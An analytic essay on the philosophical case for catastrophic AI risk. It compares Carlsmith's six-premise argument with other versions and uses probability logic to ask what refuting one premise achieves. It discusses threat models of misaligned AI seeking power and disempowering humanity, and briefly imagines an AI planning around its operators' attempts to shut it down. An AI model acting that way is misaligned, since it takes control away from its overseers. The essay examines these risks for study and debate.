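# Can the case for catastrophic AI risk be refuted one premise at a time?

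## The argument for catastrophic AI risk and its premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have defended the concern in books, and other prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, share it. In the version philosophers discuss most, AI systems gain power in pursuit of aims nobody meant them to have, until humans no longer control their own future. Several authors have set out this version as a list of premises leading to a conclusion. Critics usually attack a single premise.

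These exchanges often change neither side's mind. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the premise that, roughly, agents of many kinds would seek power, and argues that its leading defences fail to establish a version strong enough for the argument. Rob Bensinger takes the other side in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of the danger. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Bensinger lists ten reasons for alarm and grants that each difficulty could probably be addressed on its own, but he thinks that together they still leave humanity in a very dark situation. He quotes with approval the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds that one can reject most of the detailed assumptions and reach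 the same result.

Thorstad and Bensinger may both be right. Thorstad's objection, if it succeeds, removes the support that one premise gave the conclusion, but the conclusion would still have other support if Bensinger's claim is correct. How much either point matters depends on what the premises are and how they are related.

### The ideas behind the argument

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its designers did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes this from ordinary malfunction. A system designed to make money on the stock market malfunctions if it loses money by misjudging a share price, because it is still pursuing the intended aim. A misaligned system pursues the wrong aim, perhaps very well. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company,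 as opposed to one who gives a poor presentation. A system does not have to be conscious to be misaligned, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that it does as a common misconception. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry.

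On this view, some misaligned systems are dangerous because they seek power, meaning they acquire resources, influence or freedom from correction as a means to other aims. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid that, against its designers' wishes, sends electricity to one town and cuts off another in certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and could be very harmful, but the harm is limited to what the system can do with the power it already has, and people can step in and fix it. A system that hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take the grid out of its hands, would be a different sort of problem because it would be working against people's efforts to fix it.

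The reason to expect such behaviour is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final aims would tend to seek the same means, including power. Money, computing capacity and continued operation help with almost any project. Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, though controlling these objects earned no reward in itself. Carlsmith adds that the environment is very simple and that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to the agents, so the example shows the mechanism but is weak evidence of how strong it is in the wider world.

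Thorstad distinguishes three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis. The weakest is that power would help agents reach many different goals. A stronger version is that many agents will in fact pursue power. The third, much stronger, is that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest version, but much of what people say in favour of instrumental convergence supports only the weakest.

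Orthogonality is the companion thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final aim. It implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that aims to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but will not lead it to discover that it ought to win. Bostrom's formulation concerns only what is possible in principle, however, and Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and particular aims might still go together in practice. The thesis therefore removes a guarantee of safety, but the rest of the argument has to provide a reason to expect harm.

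### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad calls Carlsmith's formulation a leading one among many. It is the natural reference point because Carlsmith deliberately defined his terms and assigned a probability to every step. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he recalls that his team wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow its views about AI, and either come to agree or show where those views were wrong.

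The report concerns AI systems that have all three of the following properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, about as well as people do, the consequences of gaining or losing power over humans. The table gives the premises in plain words, under Thorstad's labels. Each figure in the third column is a conditional probability, Carlsmith's estimate of how likely the premise is if all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the running product of these figures.

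| Premise | By 2070 … | Carlsmith's figure | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 21% |
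| Power-Seeking | some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of $1 trillion or more | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The report's estimate is therefore roughly 5%. Carlsmith assigns his two lowest probabilities, both 40%, to Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. On Alignment Difficulty, he expects it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks unintended power under any physically possible circumstances. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet once people deploy it, and he thinks testing, monitoring and selection against bad behaviour during training might help a great deal with those. On Disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about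 six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of everything, and the world might well respond effectively before the damage went that far. His doubt about Incentives comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of them planning in the relevant sense, could do the work people want done.

Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He made the 65% forecast for Possibility in April 2021, when he used GPT-3 as his example of a language model. He says that a deadline later than 2070 would raise the total probability, but he thinks the main reasoning does not depend on any particular period.

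In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, and the text still has the old ones, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed. He never presented the original 5% as firm. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the median view there.

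The report's author treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk, since a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some premises were false. This limits what a critic can achieve by refuting one premise. Discussing the draft with readers in Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he named Incentives and Alignment Difficulty as the premises most likely to be false in such a catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident even though it did not look attractive to deploy. He did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, but even half would be a sizeable share to leave outside the six premises.

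The number of premises is also partly a matter of presentation. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three: the systems become possible, aligning them is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones, and the misaligned ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. He gives these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. A critic of Incentives would find no separate premise to attack in this version, but part of the doubt about it has moved into the 35%, which is lower than the earlier 40% because it no longer assumes that strong incentives exist. Thorstad works from a shorter version of the whole report, which Carlsmith prepared for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. Even Thorstad's close restatement changes the argument by dropping the conditions and treating every premise as a free-standing claim.

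### Three other formulations

Other authors' versions of the argument differ more. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines what she takes to be the basic case in three parts, then lists the gaps she sees in it. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Second, if the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will take control of it, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources.

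Grace's outline omits Carlsmith's Possibility premise, since it begins with an "if" and gives no date. Incentives becomes one of several reasons for the claim about goal-directedness. The others are that training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally, and that a system with somewhat inconsistent goals may come under pressure to make them consistent. The outline combines Alignment Difficulty and Catastrophe into the claim that the goals will be as bad as an empty universe, which is much stronger than Carlsmith's comparison of two engineering tasks. It supports this claim with an idea that is not in Carlsmith's six premises, that human values are "fragile", so an agent with nearly the right values would produce a future worth almost nothing. Power-Seeking becomes a supporting reason, and the outline leaves out the stage at which misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage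 and the world has a chance to react.

Bensinger wrote his version after David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument that AGI would bring ruin, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered that people hold the view because many separate observations have led them to it, not because of a crisp deductive argument, and that the weight of each observation differs from person to person. He still offered five premises to organise the discussion. They concern AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do.

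His first premise is that such systems, if they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake, will by default want to kill all humans if they can. The second is that by default they will not value human survival for its own sake. The third is that early systems will be capable enough to act on that desire. The fourth is that if breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to arrive in time, then, given the first three premises, the early systems will very likely kill everyone. The fifth is that such breakthroughs are very unlikely to arrive in time.

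Bensinger's argument doesn't need the Possibility and Incentives premises, because it starts from the invention of the technology. "Early" means within five years of that invention. The argument doesn't need Catastrophe either, because the outcome is extinction. Bensinger adds the claim that rescue will not come in time. Carlsmith considers that question too, but across several of his probabilities, for instance where he asks whether people will heed warnings from smaller accidents. Bensinger also states his premises more confidently, describing strong defaults and what is very likely, while Carlsmith gives two of his steps a probability of 50% or less.

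In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise covers Carlsmith's Possibility and Incentives, along with the chance that humanity bans AI research. The second covers the rest of Carlsmith's list, but doesn't mention misalignment or power-seeking. The time frame is a few thousand years. They sort the ways a premise could fail into four "survival stories": a scientific barrier, a ban, AI systems with harmless goals, or reliable detection and disabling of harmful ones. They acknowledge that this shifts the burden of proof, since sceptics must now explain how humanity will survive. It does, but shifting the burden provides no evidence about AI, and someone can find the case for destruction unproven without being committed to a theory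 of how humanity will survive.

Their definition of survival also differs. Humanity fails to survive if there is extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It still counts as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Under Carlsmith's scheme, that outcome could well satisfy Disempowerment, and he would very probably call it an existential catastrophe if nobody had chosen it.

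Other papers set out the argument differently. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises with her own claims, and she warns that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Her misalignment claim, that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human ones, is easier to satisfy than Alignment Difficulty. She also makes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, only one of which is about power-seeking.

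### Why critics want a single text

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for catastrophic AI risk is hard to answer because there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites the AI safety community. They write for the company Mechanize and want to reply to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case, but object that the book argues through parables, does not lay out its premises clearly and offers no theory that data could refute.

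This goes too far as a description of the whole literature. Carlsmith set out numbered premises with definitions in 2021, and Thorstad found them definite enough to write a paper against. But critics have no version that proponents in general have agreed to defend. Two days after Carlsmith posted his draft, Bensinger objected that its 5% estimate of disaster by 2070 amounted to about 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which he thought was far too high. Refuting Carlsmith's premises would not have refuted Bensinger's own reasons, which he had never said depended on them.

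An objection to one version of the argument may not apply to the others, because their premises differ. Showing that nobody will build sufficiently powerful AI before 2070 would defeat Carlsmith's argument. It would not affect Grace's or Bensinger's, which assume that the systems exist, or that of Cappelen and his co-authors, which allows a few thousand years. Proof that AI systems cannot overtake humans abruptly would weaken Bensinger's argument, which requires early systems to be able to kill everyone. It would do much less damage to Grace's outline, which allows for a gradual takeover, or to Carlsmith's report, which does not treat speed as essential. An argument that rule by AI might be benign would challenge Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise but none of Bensinger's premises.

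Proponents who switch from one version of the argument to another must still defend the new version's premises. Someone who answers an objection to Carlsmith's Incentives premise by pointing out that Bensinger doesn't need it is then relying on Bensinger's own premises, including that these systems would by default want everyone dead and that no breakthrough will come in time. Those claims are stronger than any of Carlsmith's six premises, and his arguments for giving individual premises probabilities such as 40% or 65% do not establish them.

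## What the failure of one premise does to a conclusion

Suppose a critic convinces even an argument's defenders that one of its premises is false. This could mean only that the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though something else might. It could also mean that the conclusion is less likely than it seemed, or that it is false. People who say that someone has "refuted the case" for AI risk often don't make clear which of these they mean, and showing that the conclusion is false takes much more evidence than showing that the argument fails to support it.

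Inferring that a conclusion is false because a premise is false is a fallacy known as denying the antecedent. It has the form "if P, then C; P is false; so C is false." For example, a rail strike would make Anna late for work, but if there is no strike, she could still be late because she overslept. In Carlsmith's argument, P is the combination of six premises. If all six are true, there will be an existential catastrophe by 2070. If one is false, the argument gives no information about whether there will be a catastrophe.

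Inferring that a conclusion is false because a premise is false is legitimate only if the conclusion could not be true unless the premise were. Edgington (1995) tells a story in *The Logic of Uncertainty* that happens to illustrate this. John, a student, reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying in the opposite direction to an appointment, and infers that Dullard is lecturing. If Bright lectures after all, John's premise that Bright isn't lecturing is false, and so is his conclusion that Dullard is, unless the two men lecture together.

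A critic who wants to show that AI will not cause a catastrophe needs to refute a premise that must be true for a catastrophe to happen. A good candidate is the claim that people will eventually build AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity, since hardly any version of the argument works without it. Refuting Carlsmith's premise about incentives would not be enough, because he allows that a catastrophe could happen even if that premise is false.

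Many objections do not show that a premise is false. Thorstad's, for example, targets the leading defences of strong instrumental convergence, and the thesis could be true even if they all fail. If they do fail, a reader who believed in the danger only because of them should return to the estimate she would have had without them, while a reader who had other reasons should change her estimate less.

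### The load of a premise

The law of total probability turns these distinctions into numbers. Let C be the catastrophe and A some premise. Since A is either true or false, the probability of C is the sum of two parts:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

The same formula works if A stands for all six of Carlsmith's premises together. On his figures they have a 5.1% chance of all being true, and in that case the catastrophe is certain, because the sixth premise is that humanity's loss of power is an existential catastrophe. In the remaining 94.9% of cases at least one premise is false. If r is the probability of a catastrophe in those cases, the total is

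0.051 + 0.949r

With r at zero this is 5.1%. With r at 0.1 it is about 14.6%.

The value of r depends partly on the conclusion. Carlsmith estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true. For that narrow conclusion, r is zero by definition, so refuting any premise refutes the conclusion. But he also says that this is not the only version of the worry. For the broader conclusion that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, r is an open question that the six premises do not help to answer. His guess that cases outside the premises made up no more than about half of the risk implies that r is about 5% or less.

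If a critic refutes A, then P(A) becomes zero and the total becomes P(C given not A). The load of a premise is the size of that fall:

load of A = P(C) − P(C given not A)

This equals P(A) × [P(C given A) − P(C given not A)]. So a premise's load is large if the premise was fairly likely to be true and its truth makes the conclusion much more likely. The table applies the definition to Carlsmith's figures and assumes for simplicity that r is the same whichever premise fails.

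| r | Total risk | Risk after one premise is refuted | Load of that premise | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 5.1 points | all of it |
| 2% | 7.0% | 2% | 5.0 points | 72% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 10% | 4.6 points | 32% |
| 20% | 24.1% | 20% | 4.1 points | 17% |

The critic's objection is equally sound in every row, but it removes the whole risk in the top row and only about a sixth of it in the bottom row. Two people can therefore agree that an objection to a premise succeeds and still disagree about whether it matters, if they have different views about r.

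All six premises in the table carry the same load, even though Carlsmith gives Catastrophe a probability of 95% and Alignment Difficulty 40%, because the remaining risk is r whichever one fails. Loads differ only if a catastrophe is more likely after some failures than after others. Suppose there is no chance of a catastrophe by 2070 if Possibility fails, but r is still 10% on average. If the risk is the same after a failure of any of the other five premises, it must then be about 16%. Refuting Possibility would lower the total risk from 14.6% to zero, a load of 14.6 points. Refuting one of the others would lower it to about 10.3% (the 65% chance that the systems are possible, multiplied by that 16%), a load of 4.3 points.

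An objection that only weakens a premise lowers the total probability by less than a full refutation would. If r stays at 10%, a critic who persuades Carlsmith to halve his estimate for Alignment Difficulty, from 40% to 20%, lowers the total from 14.6% to 12.3%, half the reduction a full refutation would achieve.

In all of these sums, the critic's discovery changes the probability of one premise and nothing else, but the reason a premise fails can also change r. Alignment Difficulty might be false because researchers have learned to read an AI system's aims directly. The same technique would help them catch a dangerous system that somebody had deployed by accident, so r would fall too. The premise might instead be false because misaligned systems turn out to be so erratic that nobody wants to use them. That would reduce r much less, since a system nobody wants to use can still escape from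 a laboratory.

### How much doubt the premises pass on

Proponents have a related problem because none of their premises is certain. They need to know how probable the conclusion of a valid argument must be when its premises are only probable. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. If the uncertainty of a claim is one minus its probability, then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This result was central to the philosopher Ernest Adams's work on probability and logic, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the original proof, in 1966.

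If a conclusion follows from six premises that are each 95% likely, the six uncertainties of 5% add up to 30%. The conclusion is therefore at least 70% likely, however the premises are related. If the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is slightly higher, about 73.5%.

Edgington demonstrates the theorem with a matchbox of length 1. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in the box and represent premises with probabilities of 90% and 80%. End to end they would measure 1.7, so to fit in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap represents the cases in which both premises are true. In a valid argument the conclusion is true in all of those cases, so it is at least 70% likely. Its uncertainty is therefore at most 30%, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 10% and 20%. Likewise, if John is 99% sure of each of his two premises, he should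 be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing. A third premise adds another match, which has to overlap with the overlap of the first two.

A valid argument with many premises can have a false conclusion even when each premise is almost certain. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but the conclusion that every ticket will lose is false. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) gives the general limit. If each premise has the same uncertainty, the number of premises must stay below one divided by that uncertainty to guarantee the conclusion a probability above zero, unless the argument has some redundancy. With twenty premises at 95% each, the conclusion's probability could be zero.

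Carlsmith's argument has only six premises, but their uncertainties are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. These add up to 215%, so the sum doesn't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. Carlsmith gets a lower bound of 5.1% by multiplying the premises' probabilities, which he can do because they are conditional probabilities. Adams and Levine mention that products of probabilities can set the bound when an argument contains conditional premises, but they leave that case for a later paper.

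Both methods give a minimum for the conclusion's probability but no maximum. If one of the six premises at 95% turns out to be false, the uncertainties add up to 125%, and the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 70%. Its probability could be anything from zero to one. Adams and Levine also state a partial converse, that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion can be as uncertain as the sum allows. It need not be that uncertain, so a critic who has removed the guarantee still has to give a reason for thinking the conclusion unlikely.

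The theorem also requires the argument to be valid. Edgington points out that if Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If they are playing tennis instead, the same figures are consistent with any probability that Mary will beat Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue even if Sue beats Mary.

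Thorstad objects to the instrumental convergence argument partly because the weakest version of the thesis, though very probable, doesn't entail the strongest. Proponents can close the gap by adding the missing step as a premise, but they then have to add its uncertainty to that of the other premises.

### Premises that an argument can spare

Some arguments contain more premises than they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in symbols, which can be illustrated with a traveller's plans. She concludes that the ferry will run and that either a bus or a train will get her to the harbour. Her premises are that the ferry will run (probability 10/11), that the bus will run (9/11), that the train will run (9/11) and that the sea will be warm (7/11). The uncertainty of each premise is one minus its probability. These uncertainties add up to 9/11, so the premises guarantee only that her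 conclusion has a probability of at least 2/11. The sea's temperature is irrelevant to the conclusion, and leaving it out lowers the sum to 5/11 and raises the guaranteed minimum to 6/11.

Adams and Levine improve on this by taking into account that she needs only the bus or the train, not both. They call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it, and they call an essential set minimal if no smaller part of it is essential. They divide each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest minimal essential set it belongs to. The ferry is essential by itself, so its 1/11 counts in full. The bus and the train form an essential pair, so half of each one's uncertainty counts. The sea belongs to no such set, so it adds nothing to the sum. The sum is now 3/11, so the probability of the conclusion is at least 8/11, or about 73%.

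If the company cancels the bus, the ferry and the train still entail the conclusion. Their uncertainties add up to 3/11, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is still 8/11. But if the three services fail independently, the probability that she has a route falls from about 88% to about 74%. That fall of about 14 points is the bus's load, even though the argument is valid without the bus. The fall could be larger if snow stopped the bus, because snow may stop the train too.

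A premise can also be essential to an argument and have no load. If Anna oversleeps every morning, the argument that a strike will make her late still depends on the strike, but the strike has no load because she would be late without it. A critic can establish whether a premise is essential by reading Carlsmith's report closely, since that depends only on the logic of the argument. Judging the premise's load requires a view about AI, because load depends on what else might make the conclusion true.

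Redundancy can protect an argument with very many premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which each report "this person is a Democrat" has a 2% chance of being false. If all 1,000 say they are Democrats, the probability that every one of them is could still be zero, but the probability that more than 900 are is at least 80%. Proving one report false would refute the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats, but would lower the minimum probability that more than 900 are only to 79.8%.

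### Chains and cables

Textbooks on reasoning draw a similar distinction between linked and convergent arguments. In a linked argument, the premises form a single reason, and each gives little support without the others, like the ferry and the means of getting to it. In a convergent argument, each premise supports the conclusion on its own. For example, a doctor may suspect pneumonia because of a patient's cough, fever and X-ray. If the thermometer is broken, the cough and the X-ray still support the diagnosis.

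In the best-known image for this, Peirce wrote that philosophical reasoning should form "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", as long as they are numerous enough and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link (*Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, 1868). Haack (2020), in *From the Chain to the Cable*, says Peirce was criticizing Descartes, who modelled philosophy on mathematical proof and so relied on a single thread of inference, often with premises that were easy to overlook. Peirce wanted philosophers to imitate the successful sciences, which start from premises that people can examine and trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one.

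A chain of uncertain premises is usually weaker than its weakest link, because the doubts accumulate. Carlsmith assigns 40% to each of his weakest premises and 5% to the whole chain. An argument built like a cable is strong only if its fibres are independent, so three newspapers that repeat one rumour count as a single fibre.

Most versions of the case for AI risk combine premises that must all hold with separate reasons that support the same claim. Grace's outline needs each of its main claims, but it gives three separate reasons for the first, about goal-directedness, so answering one of them weakens that claim without removing it. Bensinger's case draws on many more separate observations. A critic would do best to look for an assumption that many of these observations share, since an objection to it would affect all of those at once.

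Another pair of terms, "conjunctive" and "disjunctive", describes what would cause a disaster rather than what would justify belief in one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions together, which makes the disaster no more probable than the least probable condition. It calls a model disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough, which makes the disaster at least as probable as the most probable condition. The entry gives Carlsmith's model as an example of a conjunctive model and one by Soares as an example of a disjunctive model.

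The entry says Carlsmith models six conditions that "must be true for the existential catastrophe to occur", which is correct only for his narrow conclusion. For the broad one, it would mean setting r at zero, which he does not do. The entry does add that both kinds of model are simplifications, and that a disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. In that case, refuting one of the first two would reduce the risk to the probability of the third.

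### Dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion had a very similar dispute about twenty years before the current one about AI. They disagreed over whether historical evidence could establish Christian doctrine, and the resurrection of Jesus in particular. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga objected that such a case has to start with the existence of God and add one claim after another until it reaches Christianity. Each added claim is uncertain, so the probability falls with each step and can never exceed the probability that God exists. Plantinga is a Christian, and he could consistently reject this argument while accepting its conclusion.

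Timothy McGrew defended the historical case in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Plantinga replied in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and Timothy and Lydia McGrew published a rejoinder, *On the historical argument* (2006), in the same issue of *Philosophia Christi*. Lydia McGrew later gave her side of the dispute in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), where she maintained that she and her husband had refuted the objection.

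Their main point concerns the difference between a claim's prior probability, before one considers some piece of evidence, and its posterior probability, afterwards. Plantinga took the probability that God exists on general background knowledge, without the testimony about the resurrection, and used it as an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection given that testimony. But testimony that supports the resurrection also supports the existence of a God who could bring it about, so it raises the limit.

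Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose the prior probability of God's existence is 50% and that of the resurrection is 1%, and that the testimony is a thousand times more likely if the resurrection happened than if it did not. The posterior probability of the resurrection is then about 91%, far above the supposed ceiling of 50%. The probability of God's existence also rises, to about 95%, so the resurrection is still the less probable of the two, as it must be.

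Thomas Crisp revived the objection in 2009 in a form that avoids the mistake. He argued that, on any one body of evidence, the resurrection cannot be much more probable than the existence of some god, because the resurrection practically entails that a god exists. So if historical evidence makes the resurrection very probable, it must also greatly raise the probability that a god exists. Crisp doubted that it could, since we can hardly predict what evidence to expect from the bare idea of a god. Even if the evidence were twice as likely with a god as without one, a 50% prior probability that a god exists would rise only to 67%.

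Lydia McGrew replied that evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis even if the hypothesis gave no reason to expect it, as long as the evidence would be far less likely if the hypothesis were false. She imagines that she has never heard of Croatia and receives an e-mail with philosophical questions from a man there. She has no idea how likely Croatians are to write to her, but the e-mail is good evidence that this one has. She also objected that Crisp had tried to limit the force of the historical evidence without examining it in detail.

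Plantinga was right that doubts accumulate along a chain, and that a claim is never more probable than something it entails. Richard Swinburne, whose historical case was one of Plantinga's targets, agrees in his *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that one must first argue for the existence of God from background knowledge. The McGrews were right that the upper limit on a claim's probability has to be calculated on all of the evidence. Neither point shows how strong the evidence for the resurrection is. Lydia McGrew thinks it is very strong because natural explanations of the testimony are so improbable, but that is a historical claim that the probability calculus cannot establish.

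Critics of the case for AI risk can make the same mistake as Plantinga. If a deployed AI system planned its way around its operators' attempts to shut it down, that would be evidence for Power-Seeking and also evidence that systems of the relevant kind are possible. A critic would make the mistake by taking account of the incident under Power-Seeking but keeping Carlsmith's 65% for Possibility as the upper limit on the conclusion's probability.

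The analogy is imperfect in two ways. The first difference favours the proponents of AI risk. The resurrection, understood as an act of God, entails that God exists, so a proof of atheism would refute it, but a catastrophe caused by AI does not entail every one of Carlsmith's premises, so refuting one of them may not rule it out. The second difference favours the critics. Defenders of the resurrection can appeal to testimony about the event itself and use it to support the earlier steps in their case. Nobody can offer testimony about an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so the evidence has to bear on the earlier premises, and the later ones, from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent loss of human power, depend much more on argument.

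## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is the product of six probabilities. Some people who are more worried about AI than he is think this method produces estimates that are far too low. They make the same complaint about estimates by sceptics, one of whom split the argument into five stages and arrived at 2.6%.

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability. For three claims A, B and C, it is

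P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and longer chains continue in the same way. Each claim after the first needs its probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Suppose a magician's coin has either two heads or two tails, and the audience has no idea which. The chance of ten heads in a row is 50%, because the first head settles all the others. A spectator who gives every toss 50% and multiplies gets about 0.1%.

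The chain rule is a theorem, so when a staged estimate comes out too low, either the forecaster's probabilities were too low or the event could also happen without some of the listed stages. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying underestimated probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, warns that the technique can make almost anything look improbable, including things that happen.

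### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who at the time ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump would have to get through six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame at the party convention. In the passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that 2% is the result of assuming a 50% chance of survival at each stage. (The exact product is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.)

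Trump won the Republican nomination. By late March 2016 he had passed four of the six stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put that chance at 75%. Arbital allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August, but argues that Silver should have expected a Trump who had already passed four stages to be a stronger candidate than the one he first imagined.

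*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver instead mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model behind the early forecasts, which were subjective odds written as percentages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he called the forecasts overconfident but warned that a single event is a poor test of a probability and that hindsight can lead to overcorrection. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he says 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

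With six equal stages, a total of 10% to 15% requires a probability of 68% to 73% at each, so underestimating each stage by about twenty points is enough to produce the 2%. The neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang distrusted the revised figure, remarking in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He thinks Silver's real mistake was to go beyond the polls, which had favoured Trump for a long time. If so, Silver could have made the same mistake without multiplying stages, and the example is less clear evidence against the method than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests.

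### Failing to update on the earlier stages

Silver certainly knew that he had to use conditional probabilities. According to Arbital, this is difficult because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

For example, suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. In this invented case, a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing any stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the same as Trump's in Silver's forecast. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance of passing the next stage rises.

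| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier successes | Chance of getting this far | The same with 50% at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6.3% |
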